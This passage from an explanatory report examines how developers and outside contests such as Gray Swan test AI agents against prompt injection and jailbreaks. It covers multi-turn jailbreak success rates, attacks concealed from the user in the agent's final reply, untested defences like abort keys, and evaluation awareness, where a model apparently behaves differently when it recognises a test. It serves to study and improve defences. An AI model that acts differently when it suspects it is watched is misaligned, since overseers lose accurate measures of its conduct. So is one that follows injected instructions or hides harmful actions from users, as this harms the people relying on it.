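Developers are involved in nearly all of these tests. Anthropic designed and ran the browser test. Gray Swan is a separate company, but AI developers sponsor its competition. The paper about the early round has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from British and American government institutes. The developers also receive the successful attacks on their own models and can use them to improve those models.

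This arrangement helps because few outsiders could afford to make hundreds of thousands of attempts on the newest models. Anthropic has also published unflattering results, such as the 90.93% figure for Opus 5 and the problem with its own fallback. But a developer still decides which tests go into a system card and which models appear in the tables.

VentureBeat compared what several developers disclose and argued that outside testing is needed to show how defences weaken under sustained attack. It cited a Promptfoo test of GPT-5.2, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation over several turns. That test concerned jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its own rules, so its numbers don't apply to prompt injection, though persistence had a similar effect on Opus 4.6.

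A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, signals inside the model connected an awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

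These audits test for misconduct by the model itself, and nobody appears to have published the equivalent figure for injection tests. An artificial website with an odd instruction on it might well look like a test, and a model that suspects one may be more careful than usual. The effect could also be negligible. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

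### Windows and keys in these tests

The Shade tests turn probes and thinking on and off, and the browser test does the same with auto mode. None of these tests varies window exclusion or the abort key, so the published rates can't show whether an agent is safer when its terminal is out of view or when a person can stop it with one key.

Excluding the agent's own terminal window would probably make little difference to the competition's computer-use results, because the attacker's text was in the pages the agent had to use. The organisers built these pages as small web interfaces for tasks such as moderating content and approving requests.

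The competition does not test the abort key, because no user is there to press it and the agent finishes its turn before anyone judges the result. Attackers have to hide the attack from the user only in the final reply, so an attack can count as successful even if the harmful click was visible on the screen for several seconds. An attentive user with an abort key might have stopped some of those attacks.

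According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection and other developers are sponsoring Gray Swan's newest project, a three-week public contest with large prizes for injection attacks on production agent harnesses. This is closer to what a test of window exclusion or abort keys would require, because both are features of the harness. A contest of this kind could run the same agent with each defence on and off.
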